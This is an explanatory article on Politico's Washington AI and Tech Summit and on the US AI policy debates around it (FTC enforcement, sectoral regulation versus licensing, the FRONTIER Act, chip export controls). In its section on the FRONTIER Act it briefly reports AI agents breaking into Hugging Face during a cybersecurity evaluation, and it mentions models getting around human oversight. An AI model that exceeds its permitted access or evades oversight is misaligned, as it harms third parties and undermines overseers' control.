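# Politico's AI and Tech Summit in Washington, 2023 and 2024

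## What the summit is, and where AI policy stood in September 2023

The Politico AI and Tech Summit is a one-day technology policy conference in Washington, run by Politico, a news organisation that covers American politics and government. Politico's journalists interview members of Congress, federal officials and company executives on stage. The 2023 summit took place on 27 September, ten months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and the 2024 summit on 17 September, seven weeks before a presidential election.

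The 2023 summit took place at Autoshop, an event space at 416 Morse Street in north-east Washington. The event page, Politico's *AI & Tech Summit* (2023), listed a programme from 12:30 to 6 p.m., with a light lunch beforehand, a cocktail reception afterwards and an online platform for remote viewers. Admission was free. GovEvents' *POLITICO's AI & Tech Summit* (2023), a listing in an events directory, gave an expected attendance of 400. In 2024 the summit moved to the Schuyler, an event space downtown. Robertson (2024), in *Washington sees AI everywhere*, covered that edition for Politico's Digital Future Daily newsletter, which went out during the summit with a link to the livestream. One of the speakers, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, took part remotely.

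### Who asks the questions

After the welcome remarks, the 2023 agenda had fourteen sessions. Six were interviews in which one Politico journalist questioned one guest. Lina Khan had the opening slot, with Politico's antitrust reporter, Josh Sisco. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, and a calendar entry from the FTC (2023) marked the interview as open to the press. The other five guests on the agenda were:

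- Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts
- Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana
- Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, in a live session of the POLITICO Tech podcast
- Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril
- Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of artificial intelligence

Another four sessions were panels on regulation, climate, trust in AI, and the supply of computer chips, each with a moderator from the newsroom. The panels on regulation and on trust in AI included both members of Congress and company executives, while the other two had former officials but no serving ones. Stephen Heuser, Politico's global technology editor, moderated the panel on regulation, "Walking the Tightrope of Innovation and Regulation". His guests were Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican; Michael Kratsios,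 a former chief technology officer of the United States who had become a managing director at the AI company Scale AI; and Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank.

Three sessions were labeled "executive conversation". These were also stage interviews and would have looked much like the others to the audience, but the interviewers came from Politico's business side. Cally Baute and Rachel Loeffler were general managers of two of Politico's business divisions, and Heidi Sommer was vice president for client partnerships. All three guests worked for sponsors of the event or for a sponsor's subsidiary. The remaining session was a five-minute speech by a sponsor.

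The GovEvents listing named four sponsors and their sponsorship levels. General Motors was not among them, but Politico's agenda listed a General Motors executive as the speaker for "Supporting Sponsor Remarks". Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, had no one on the agenda under its own name. Its link to the programme is Mailchimp, an email marketing company it bought in 2021.

| Sponsor | Level | Executive on the agenda | Session | Questioner |
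|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuit | Presenting | Jon Fasoli, Mailchimp | Executive conversation, 20 minutes | Cally Baute, business side |
| Qualcomm | Presenting | Durga Malladi | Executive conversation, 20 minutes | Rachel Loeffler, business side |
| Salesforce | Partner | Eric Loeb | Executive conversation, 20 minutes | Heidi Sommer, business side |
| General Motors | Supporting | Omar Vargas | Sponsor remarks, 5 minutes | None |
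| IBM | Contributing | Christina Shim | Panel "Can AI Save the Earth?", 40 minutes among four guests | Evan Lehmann, editor at E&E News |

IBM is the only sponsor in the table without its own slot. Shim, who ran its sustainability software business, sat on a panel moderated by an editor from E&E News, Politico's sister publication on energy and the environment. Among the higher-level sponsors, stage time followed the level of sponsorship. The presenting and partner sponsors had twenty minutes each and the supporting sponsor had five, while the two senators had fifteen each. The four sponsor slots took up 65 minutes, about a fifth of the five-and-a-half-hour programme.

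The agenda alone doesn't show that everyone listed took part. There is better evidence for two of the lawmakers, because Politico's *Why AI is such a hard problem for DC* (2023), the newsletter that followed the summit, reported remarks by Markey and by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat on the panel about trust in AI.

The difference in format affects how reliable the summit is as evidence of what industry thought, because a manager whose job is client partnerships has less reason to press a client than an antitrust reporter has to press the head of the FTC for news. According to the agenda, Politico's reporters and editors led other sessions with people from Google DeepMind, Intel, Scale AI and Anduril. GovEvents did not name any of those four companies as sponsors, but its list may be incomplete, since it left out General Motors.

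### An "annual" summit

The 2023 event page invited readers to "our annual AI & Tech Summit", and the word holds up. Politico had staged what it called its inaugural tech summit two years earlier, under the title "At a Digital Crossroads: Washington and Silicon Valley". The trade association NetChoice, whose president was on a panel, gives the date as 15 September 2021 in *Steve DelBianco in “Politico’s Tech Summit”* (2021). For the following year there is a notice from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. The CFTC's *Commissioner Pham to Participate on a Panel at POLITICO’s AI & Tech Summit* (2022) announced a session for 29 September 2022 at the Hotel Washington. The 2023 edition was therefore the third in the series, and at least the second with AI in its name. (Politico also planned an "AI & Tech Summit" in Brussels for 21 April 2022, according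 to a listing on Qwoted (2022), but that was a separate event about European law.)

AI was thus in the summit's title before ChatGPT existed, but it did not yet dominate the programme. The 2021 announcement, preserved in the Benton Institute's *Tech Summit*, listed talks on competition, consumer privacy, social media content moderation, the technology race with China and the digital divide, but did not mention AI. In 2022 the CFTC advertised a panel titled "The Crypto Revolution Meets Washington". In 2023 the first sentence of Politico's invitation gave generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code on request, as its only example of an emerging technology. The first theme it listed was how to encourage generative AI while keeping "appropriate guardrails" around it.

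Politico held the summit again on 16 September 2025. Leading Republicans criticised California's AI rules there, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). For 2026, Politico announced two new "Decoded" summits, one in Washington, scheduled for 16 September, and one in San Francisco. The San Francisco summit took place on 1 December 2026, and Mok (2026) described it from the audience in *The Tech Bros and the Pols*.

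### Washington after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a browser could type a question and get fluent prose or working computer code within seconds. Members of Congress could try it themselves, which had been difficult with most of the AI systems that specialists had warned about or promoted. By the summer of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had made AI legislation a personal project.

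That figure was Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat. As majority leader he decided which bills reached the Senate floor. On 21 June 2023 he gave a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and compared AI's effect on human knowledge with what the locomotive and electricity had done for human muscle. He then presented what he called the SAFE Innovation Framework. Ambrose (2023), writing for the American Institute of Physics, spelled out the acronym:

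- **Security:** AI should not endanger national security.
- **Accountability:** someone should answer for its misuse.
- **Foundations:** AI systems should fit with democratic values.
- **Explainability:** a system should be able to show how it arrived at a conclusion.

Innovation, the last word of the name, made a fifth pillar.

The framework listed aims but did not settle which systems a law would cover, who would enforce it or what the penalties would be. The chairs of the Senate's committees would still have to propose the legislation, Axios (2023) reported. But MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Schumer as expecting the framework to help produce federal AI policy within "months".

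The second half of Schumer's plan was a series of meetings called the AI Insight Forums. In an ordinary congressional hearing, a committee questions a few witnesses in public, and each member gets a few minutes. Schumer thought hearings were too slow and the wrong format for AI. He proposed instead to bring senators together with developers, executives, scientists and national security experts, beginning in the autumn. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Young and Rounds, helped him lead the effort. Young was on the agenda for Politico's 2023 summit, and Rounds spoke at the 2024 summit.

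The first forum met on 13 September 2023, two weeks before Politico's summit. More than 60 of the 100 senators attended, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023). The guests included Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. The meeting was closed to the press, so most of what the public learned came from people who described it afterwards. One of them told Edgerton (*Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, 2023) that Musk had advised the senators not to worry about self-driving cars. He was concerned about what he called deeper AI, and about data centres large enough to see from space, with an intelligence that is hard to comprehend.

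Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. This widely reported show of hands was weak evidence of agreement, because an executive who wanted a few light standards and an advocate who wanted a strict regulator could both have raised a hand. The guests disagreed about what the role should be. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported that opinions differed on a proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, for a new federal agency. Fortune (2023) wrote that the executives had "loosely endorsed" the idea of regulation and that the political path for a law was difficult.

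The dispute over an agency began before ChatGPT. Panellists at Politico's 2021 summit disagreed over whether the country needed a new digital regulator, according to a summary in the Benton Institute's *POLITICO holds inaugural tech summit, “At a Digital Crossroads”* (2021). They were thinking of social media and online privacy. AI broadened the question and made it much more urgent.

Critics also objected to the guest list. Roll Call counted civil rights advocates among the more than 20 guests at the first session, and Axios mentioned civil society leaders, but the famous names were overwhelmingly from industry. There was no public transcript, so outsiders could not check how much the other guests spoke. Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter, overstated industry's presence by writing that the session consisted only of powerful technology executives, whose companies had lobbied against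 regulation for years. Lazzaro granted that later forums included a wider range of informed people.

By September 2023, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, with no legal penalty for breaking them, and was preparing an executive order. A president can do both without Congress. A statute binds companies and outlasts a president, but it needs votes in both chambers. The Senate was still holding meetings on AI, and Congress was struggling to pass even the bills that keep the government open.

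The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September. If Congress has not approved new spending by then, agencies without funding must send much of their staff home and stop all but essential work. In 2023 House Republicans could not agree among themselves on spending bills, and the summit took place three days before the deadline. At the time of the first forum, Axios had reported that an approaching budget deadlock was taking up Congress's attention and that quick action on AI was unlikely. Politico reported that Representative Lieu, speaking at the summit, called the shutdown fight an extra obstacle to any AI legislation.

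Congress avoided the shutdown on 30 September with a stopgap bill that funded the government until 17 November. On 3 October the House removed its Republican speaker, Kevin McCarthy, who had relied on Democratic votes to pass the bill. The House then went more than three weeks without an elected speaker and could not pass any bills, including any on AI.

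## The 2023 edition: who should regulate AI, and how

FTC chair Lina Khan was one of the few guests in 2023 who already had legal powers over AI companies. Most of the lawmakers who followed her talked about powers the government might acquire later. Her interview came the day after the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly in online retail.

### Khan and the law as it stood

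Khan argued that AI is not exempt from existing law. The FTC's main statute prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition, whatever the technology, so it covers lies about what a chatbot can do just as it covers lies about a vacuum cleaner. Khan told the audience that the consumer protection part of the statute extends to AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Chair Warns Artificial Intelligence Industry of Vigorous Enforcement* (2023).

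Khan also wanted simpler rules. Many American antitrust cases depend on a long inquiry into a practice's effects on the market, and defendants can contest the evidence for years. A bright-line rule settles in advance which practices are legal. Khan thought such rules would be clearer for businesses and "much more administrable", and she wanted to work with Congress on them. But a simple rule will prohibit some harmless conduct and allow harmful conduct that its drafters did not foresee, which is a serious drawback in an industry whose products and contracts were changing every few months.

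The FTC could not do much of this alone. Khan acknowledged on stage that defendants were "pushing certain arguments about the FTC's authority". In April 2024 the FTC adopted a bright-line rule in another field, banning most noncompete clauses in employment contracts. A federal court in Texas struck it down that August, agreeing with challengers that the agency had no power to issue it. Congress has not passed any bright-line competition rules for AI companies.

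Third, Khan asked for more technical staff, since lawyers alone cannot test whether an algorithm does what its seller promises. The FTC had set up an Office of Technology in early 2023. The office's head, Stephanie Nguyen, said at an agency event that it had hired a group of technologists by January 2024 (FTC transcript, 2024).

A week after the summit, Khan repeated the line about exemptions at an FTC discussion of generative AI and the creative industries. The law firm Mintz (2023) noted that the three commissioners all agreed that their existing powers cover some uses of AI. But all three were Democrats, because the two Republican seats were vacant.

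In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2024 the agency announced five cases over deceptive AI products and schemes, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

On competition, Khan opened an inquiry into the largest technology companies' investments in AI start-ups. According to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024), she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their money. The inquiry ended with a staff report in January 2025, days before she lost her position as chair. The staff described how the deals might harm competition but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

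Her successor, the Republican Andrew Ferguson, kept her approach to false advertising. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had sold a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test put its accuracy at 53%. But in 2024 Ferguson had voted against the case over Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, because he did not think the FTC should punish a company for what users might do with a general tool. In December 2025, under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. AI still had no exemption from the statute, but the two chairs disagreed about how far it reached.

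### A new agency or the existing ones

Politico quoted Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, asking whether Congress would take "a broad-based approach with a new agency", perhaps like the European Union, or a sectoral approach, in which existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. The comparison with the EU was loose, because the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation, leaves most enforcement to national authorities, and the office that the European Commission later set up for it supervises mainly general-purpose models.

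Obernolte favoured the sectoral approach. His main argument was that it is easier to teach the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about AI than to teach a new AI agency about patient safety.

The argument is strong for medical products. The FDA had authorised nearly 700 medical devices that use AI by October 2023, many of them for reading scans. Its reviewers know how much harm a missed tumour can do and what evidence a manufacturer should provide. A new agency would have to hire people with this knowledge or consult the FDA. Obernolte still used the example in February 2026, when, according to MeriTalk, he told a telecommunications conference that the FDA had issued "thousands of permits" for uses of AI.

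The case for regulating AI by sector is weaker for systems that don't belong to one. The FDA's authority over a product depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it for. A general chatbot answers questions about chest pain, tax and chemistry, but its developer doesn't sell it as a product that the FDA, the tax authorities or the chemical regulators oversee. Teaching one agency about AI may be easy, but the sectoral approach requires teaching dozens, all competing with industry for the same engineers. Khan's request for technical staff shows that even an agency with a broad mandate was short of them.

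Michael Kratsios, on the same panel, agreed with Obernolte. He wanted the government to regulate uses of AI and opposed model licensing, which would require a developer to get permission before building or releasing a powerful model. Supporters of this view usually argue that harm depends on the use, because the same model can write an ordinary letter or a fraudulent one, and that licences protect the large companies that can afford the paperwork. IBM had taken a similar position in the Senate in May 2023.

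Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, was the best-known advocate of licensing at the time. He told a Senate subcommittee at the same May hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an agency that would license the most advanced general-purpose models.

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They gave three reasons why rules on use come too late for the most capable models:

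- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built.
- Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and users find ways around them.
- Once someone steals or publishes a model, copies spread and no regulator can recall them.

If these claims are right, someone has to check the model before release, and no sectoral regulator has that job. The disagreement with Kratsios is therefore about whether a model can be dangerous before anyone has used it for a particular purpose. In 2023 the evidence that it can was mostly theoretical. The two approaches are compatible, since a government could license a few very large models and leave medical software to the FDA.

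In February 2024 the House leaders of both parties created a task force on AI, with Obernolte as chairman and Ted Lieu as co-chairman. This gave Obernolte the chance to put his view into an official document. At Politico's 2024 summit, he said the task force was to write a report on "a proposed Federal regulatory framework for AI" and would hold its sixteenth hearing that week, MeriTalk reported.

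The task force published its report in December 2024, with 89 recommendations in more than 250 pages. The report endorsed regulating AI by sector and advised Congress to proceed incrementally. It had no legal force, and the task force ended with that Congress a few weeks later. Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he then pressed the House to set up a select committee on AI.

Kratsios got more direct influence. Donald Trump chose him to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Senate confirmed him in March 2025. That July, he and two other officials presented the administration's AI Action Plan. The plan included no licensing of models, and it instructed the FTC to review orders from Khan's time that might burden AI innovation. The FTC cited the plan when it cancelled the Rytr order.

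### The companies' promises and Biden's order

In September 2023 the federal government's main safety arrangement with AI developers was a set of voluntary commitments. Seven companies had made them at the White House on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more had joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

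The July companies promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities before release, with outside experts taking part
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy
- let outsiders report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to show users that audio or images came from AI
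- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

White House adviser Anne Neuberger called the commitments a bridge to legislation. Under the July text, the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on much the same subjects came into force. The text included no penalties or inspector and set no standard for an adequate test. A company could choose its own outside experts and decide how much to publish. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything then on the market. The FTC might have brought a deception case against a company that misled customers about its safety work, but the promises were so loosely worded that a breach would have been hard to prove.

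*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points. They did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. Since the researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, some companies with low scores may have had security measures they kept secret.

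Durga Malladi of Qualcomm, which had not signed the White House commitments, said at the summit that "quite a few of us have our own set of guardrails". Politico's Daniella Cheslow quoted the remark as a sign that technologists were working in a "regulation vacuum", with regulators relying partly on the companies' goodwill.

Biden partly filled the gap with an executive order on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make part of the first promise mandatory. Any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the Commerce Department and hand over the results of safety tests. The threshold was above the estimated training compute of any model then public. The order did not require anyone to get a licence.

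For most other matters Biden took the sectoral approach and gave the departments of health, labour, energy and others their own tasks. The administration also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no power to punish companies. The White House thus mostly sided with Obernolte on the question he had raised, but it also added a reporting rule for the largest models.

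Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later, Trump signed his own order establishing federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced ones. The reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress had still not passed the law that Neuberger's bridge was supposed to lead to.

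### What Congress expected of itself

Senator Todd Young was the most specific about timing. He thought it "very likely" that the Congress then in session would pass "at least some narrow pieces of an AI regulatory regime". Politico found him vague on the details, apart from a remark about automated weapons.

Young's forecast failed on any ordinary reading because he was too optimistic about the date, though he was roughly right about the kind of law to expect. That Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without passing safety rules for the companies that build AI. Its annual defence laws did include sections on AI, mostly about how the Pentagon should buy and use it. The first clear example of a narrow law was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, four months into the next Congress. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes (realistic fakes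 made with AI), and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

Lieu was more cautious, and named the looming shutdown as an obstacle. That June he had proposed a bill to create a 20-person commission, half chosen by each party, that would recommend how to regulate AI. It would have put off the choice between an agency and sector-by-sector regulation until the commission had studied it. The bill did not pass, though his task force with Obernolte did some of the same work.

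By July 2026, Lieu was blaming Republicans. He said at a conference that he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with guardrails on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). He was apparently not counting the Take It Down Act, which the House had passed 409 to 2 under that leadership.

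Senator Ed Markey made the narrowest and most urgent proposal, calling for tighter AI safety measures for children and teenagers. He had just sent Meta a letter asking it to hold back its chatbots until someone had studied their effects on young people. That same afternoon, Meta launched "an army of new chatbots", in the words of a Politico article excerpted on *In the News*, a page from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Some had the faces of celebrities. Meta did not have to comply with Markey's request or get a federal agency's approval for the launch.

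Later events justified Markey's concern. In August 2025 Meta confirmed that its internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and said it had removed those passages. In September the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, especially for minors. The powers Khan had described allowed the FTC to issue this order, but it came two years after the launch.

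### Obernolte's bill

Obernolte spent the years after the summit trying to turn his position into law. In February 2026 he still wanted sector-by-sector oversight, with rules based on the risk of each use, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He also wanted to write CAISI into law, which would give the sectoral regulators a shared source of technical advice. Politico's *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI* (2026) reported that House Republican leaders did not appear to be listening to him, although many technology lobbyists saw him as their best chance of a federal law.

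On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call, it would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which it defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the chance that a model gets around human oversight. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and several safety groups opposed it for that reason.

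These duties apply to a developer because of the model it builds, whether or not a hospital, a bank or anyone else uses it. In 2023 Obernolte had described a choice between a new agency and sectoral regulation. His draft kept the sectoral approach for uses of AI and added federal oversight of the largest developers, which was part of neither option.

He then split up the draft. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved his bill on CAISI. It would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, for which Congress had provided at most $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same problem had come up in Khan's interview. Oversight of AI depends on specialists whom an agency may not be able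 to afford.

The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. It would require independent audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The secretary of commerce could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Audits and reports are milder than model licensing because developers do not have to wait for permission. But an emergency order would let the government halt a model still in development, which is much closer to what Altman asked for in 2023 than to regulating how AI is used.

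An incident that July strengthened the case for such a power. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A rule on commercial uses would not have applied because this was a developer's test. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models and wanted a committee vote in September.

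In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when the House referred it to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), published on 17 September, reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

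## The 2023 edition: China, intelligence and the risks of AI

The last hour of the 2023 programme was mostly about China. Politico's agenda listed Palmer Luckey at 5 p.m., then a panel on computer chips, and finally Lakshmi Raman of the CIA. Lawmakers had spent the afternoon discussing rules that did not exist yet, but the government had already been restricting exports of advanced chips to China for almost a year.

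### Raman on China and the CIA's own AI

The CIA created Raman's post, director of AI, in January 2022. Her first task was to write the agency's AI strategy, which the CIA's director co-signed that July, according to GovCon Wire's *CIA’s Lakshmi Raman* (2023).

At the summit she discussed deepfakes, malware (malicious software) and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). All three are older than ChatGPT, but Raman argued that AI lets people do such things "at a scale and speed that hasn't been possible", and that the tools had become easier to get and use. For example, a phishing gang used to need someone who could write convincing emails in the victim's language, but a chatbot can write thousands of them, each tailored to the recipient's job.

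Raman said of China's AI programme, "They are growing every which way." Politico took this as a warning about AI-powered cyberattacks and disruption. Fox Business' *CIA official says China ‘growing every which way’ on artificial intelligence* described a more general concern about how China could use the technology. Her quoted remark includes no specific system, attack or date, so later events can't really confirm or refute it. Intelligence officials seldom give such details in public. Raman was also recruiting, and told the audience that "we need the people who can do this kind of work".

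The Department of Homeland Security was more specific in a threat assessment that Fox Business quoted alongside her remarks. It said foreign governments were using AI to make disinformation more believable, and hackers were using it to develop tools for larger, faster and stealthier attacks. Two years later, in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers used an American model, so the growth of China's own AI was only part of the problem.

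Raman also said the CIA wanted AI to search enormous amounts of data for trends that officers would otherwise miss, and that the agency was developing an internal chatbot to help with research and writing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by April 2025 the CIA had generative AI running on its top-secret systems. Raman said then that she could imagine AI assistants helping analysts work through reports from thousands of sources, with a human still involved. Human involvement matters in intelligence work because a chatbot can produce a fluent summary that its sources do not support.

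### Luckey's appeal to founders

Luckey's company, Anduril, makes drones and other weapons. Politico reported that he asked startup founders how stupid they would feel if they had counted on stable or improving relations with China, and then an invasion of Taiwan or another crisis led to heavy American sanctions or military action. He said they could not claim afterwards that nobody saw it coming. New companies, he said, could "choose to decouple" from China and make things elsewhere, and "there are other options for most products".

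This is an argument for decoupling as a form of insurance, and it depends on three premises. A serious break with China has to be fairly likely within the company's lifetime. The break has to come too quickly for the company to move its suppliers once it starts. And leaving China has to be cheap for a company that has not yet built its factories or signed its contracts. Decoupling is worthwhile if the probability of a break, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the extra cost of doing without China. If a break would cost a company $50 million and decoupling costs $5 million, decoupling is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%.

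Luckey talked about the probability of a crisis and the loss it would cause, but said little about the cost of preparing for it. A start-up that avoids Chinese suppliers may pay more for parts and wait longer for prototypes than its competitors. Many start-ups fail within a few years, and one that runs out of money before the crisis gains nothing from its caution. Decoupling also causes losses beyond the single firm. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that China's technology sector provides American businesses and universities with skilled labour and with revenue that pays for research. It added that the same sector supports Beijing's military build-up and repression, which is a reason for decoupling that Luckey's commercial argument did not need.

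Moving a factory also gives a company only limited protection. A device assembled in Vietnam may still contain Chinese magnets and a Taiwanese processor, and a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of processors wherever the device was assembled. In October 2025 Luckey went further, saying in Bloomberg's *Anduril’s Luckey Wants China Cut Out of US Defense Supply Chain* (2025) that the United States needed its own rare earth supply and had to "make our own chips and computers", which a start-up can't do by changing suppliers.

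Anduril was unusual in that avoiding China was close to a condition of doing business. It sells to the American military and its allies, and the Pentagon already barred Chinese-made drones and many Chinese drone parts. Luckey also had an interest in persuading people that conflict was likely. But he had followed his own advice. He told Focus Taiwan in June 2026 that about five years earlier Anduril had adopted a "China 27" policy, which took 2027 as the year to prepare for.

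His forecast of worse relations was right, although no invasion had come by June 2026. In 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods, and China restricted exports of rare earths. That December, China sanctioned 20 American defence companies and 10 executives, including Anduril and Luckey, over arms sales to Taiwan. The sanctions froze the targets' assets in China and banned people there from dealing with them, according to Fortune (2025). The damage was small for a company that had already left China. But Beijing chose these companies because they were in the arms business, so their experience is weak evidence of the risk to a maker of kitchen appliances.

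### Advanced chips and legacy chips

The chips panel dealt with the same dependence from the government's side. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration had imposed export controls meant to keep China from buying or making the chips used to train advanced AI. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip above set limits for computing power and for the speed of data exchange with other chips. The rules also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. A Harvard researcher told Fortune (2023) that by September 2023 the administration had done well at winning over foreign partners.

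The controls had an obvious gap. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, legally sold China versions of its best products with slower connections between chips. On 17 October 2023, three weeks after the summit, the Commerce Department announced tighter rules that would take effect a month later (Mintz, 2023). The new rules dropped the test of connection speed, so a powerful chip could no longer avoid the restrictions by having a slower connection.

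Sarah Stewart, a former official at the Office of the US Trade Representative who now ran the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, argued at the summit that American policies were neglecting the problem of older chips. The policies had "focused on just the most advanced" technology, she said, and equipment makers could still sell China the machines for "legacy" chips, which use manufacturing methods more than a decade old. China was investing billions of dollars in factories for these chips.

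Older chips still control brakes, washing machines, tractors and medical devices, and about 70% of the chips made worldwide are non-advanced, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*. Carmakers reported losing several hundred billion dollars in sales during the recent chip shortage, often because a single chip was missing, according to a document published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

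Stewart compared the danger to what had happened with solar panels and steel. Aaron Chatterji, a former White House economist on the same panel, said that a glut from one part of the world can have "a disastrous effect on markets". Subsidised factories produce more than buyers need, so prices fall. Companies elsewhere lose money and stop investing, and customers end up depending on the country that paid the subsidies.

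This doesn't mean Washington should extend its export controls. Such controls work when China lacks a technology and can't quickly develop it. *It’s Just One Thing after Another*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that China already had the tools and a large share of the market for legacy chips, so a ban would mostly hurt American equipment makers. CSIS also thought doing nothing was dangerous, and pointed to trade measures such as duties on unfairly cheap imports. Stewart's complaint about equipment sales suggests that she wanted more from export controls than CSIS did. But by June 2025, in *Sarah Stewart Testimony*, Stewart (2025) was describing the main threat as American reliance on foreign-made chips, a problem trade policy can address.

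Most US action on legacy chips has been in trade policy. Biden doubled the tariff on Chinese chips to 50% starting in January 2025, and his administration opened an investigation into China's legacy chip industry in its last weeks. The Trump administration concluded in December 2025 that China's practices were unfair, but it set the additional tariff at zero until June 2027. A tariff on chips also doesn't cover most Chinese legacy chips, because they usually enter the United States inside finished products.

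Policy on advanced chips has moved back and forth:

- **January 2025:** Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to much of the world. Trump stopped enforcing it in May.
- **April 2025:** the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the controls. In July it reversed the decision, and then asked for 15% of the revenue.
- **December 2025:** Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. China had not received any by April 2026.
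- **May 2026:** the Commerce Department stated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence for the most advanced chips. Some had apparently been buying them in countries such as Malaysia since enforcement of the Diffusion Rule stopped.

Most of these details come from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee by David Feith, who supports tighter controls. He argued that the controls had worked, because the Chinese company Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips' worth. Chinese companies could legally rent more through foreign data centres. On these figures, the controls have been better at holding back Chinese chipmaking than at keeping American chips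 from Chinese AI developers. Just Security published a different criticism, that constant changes to the controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, whose supply does not depend on Washington's latest deal.

### What worried the audience

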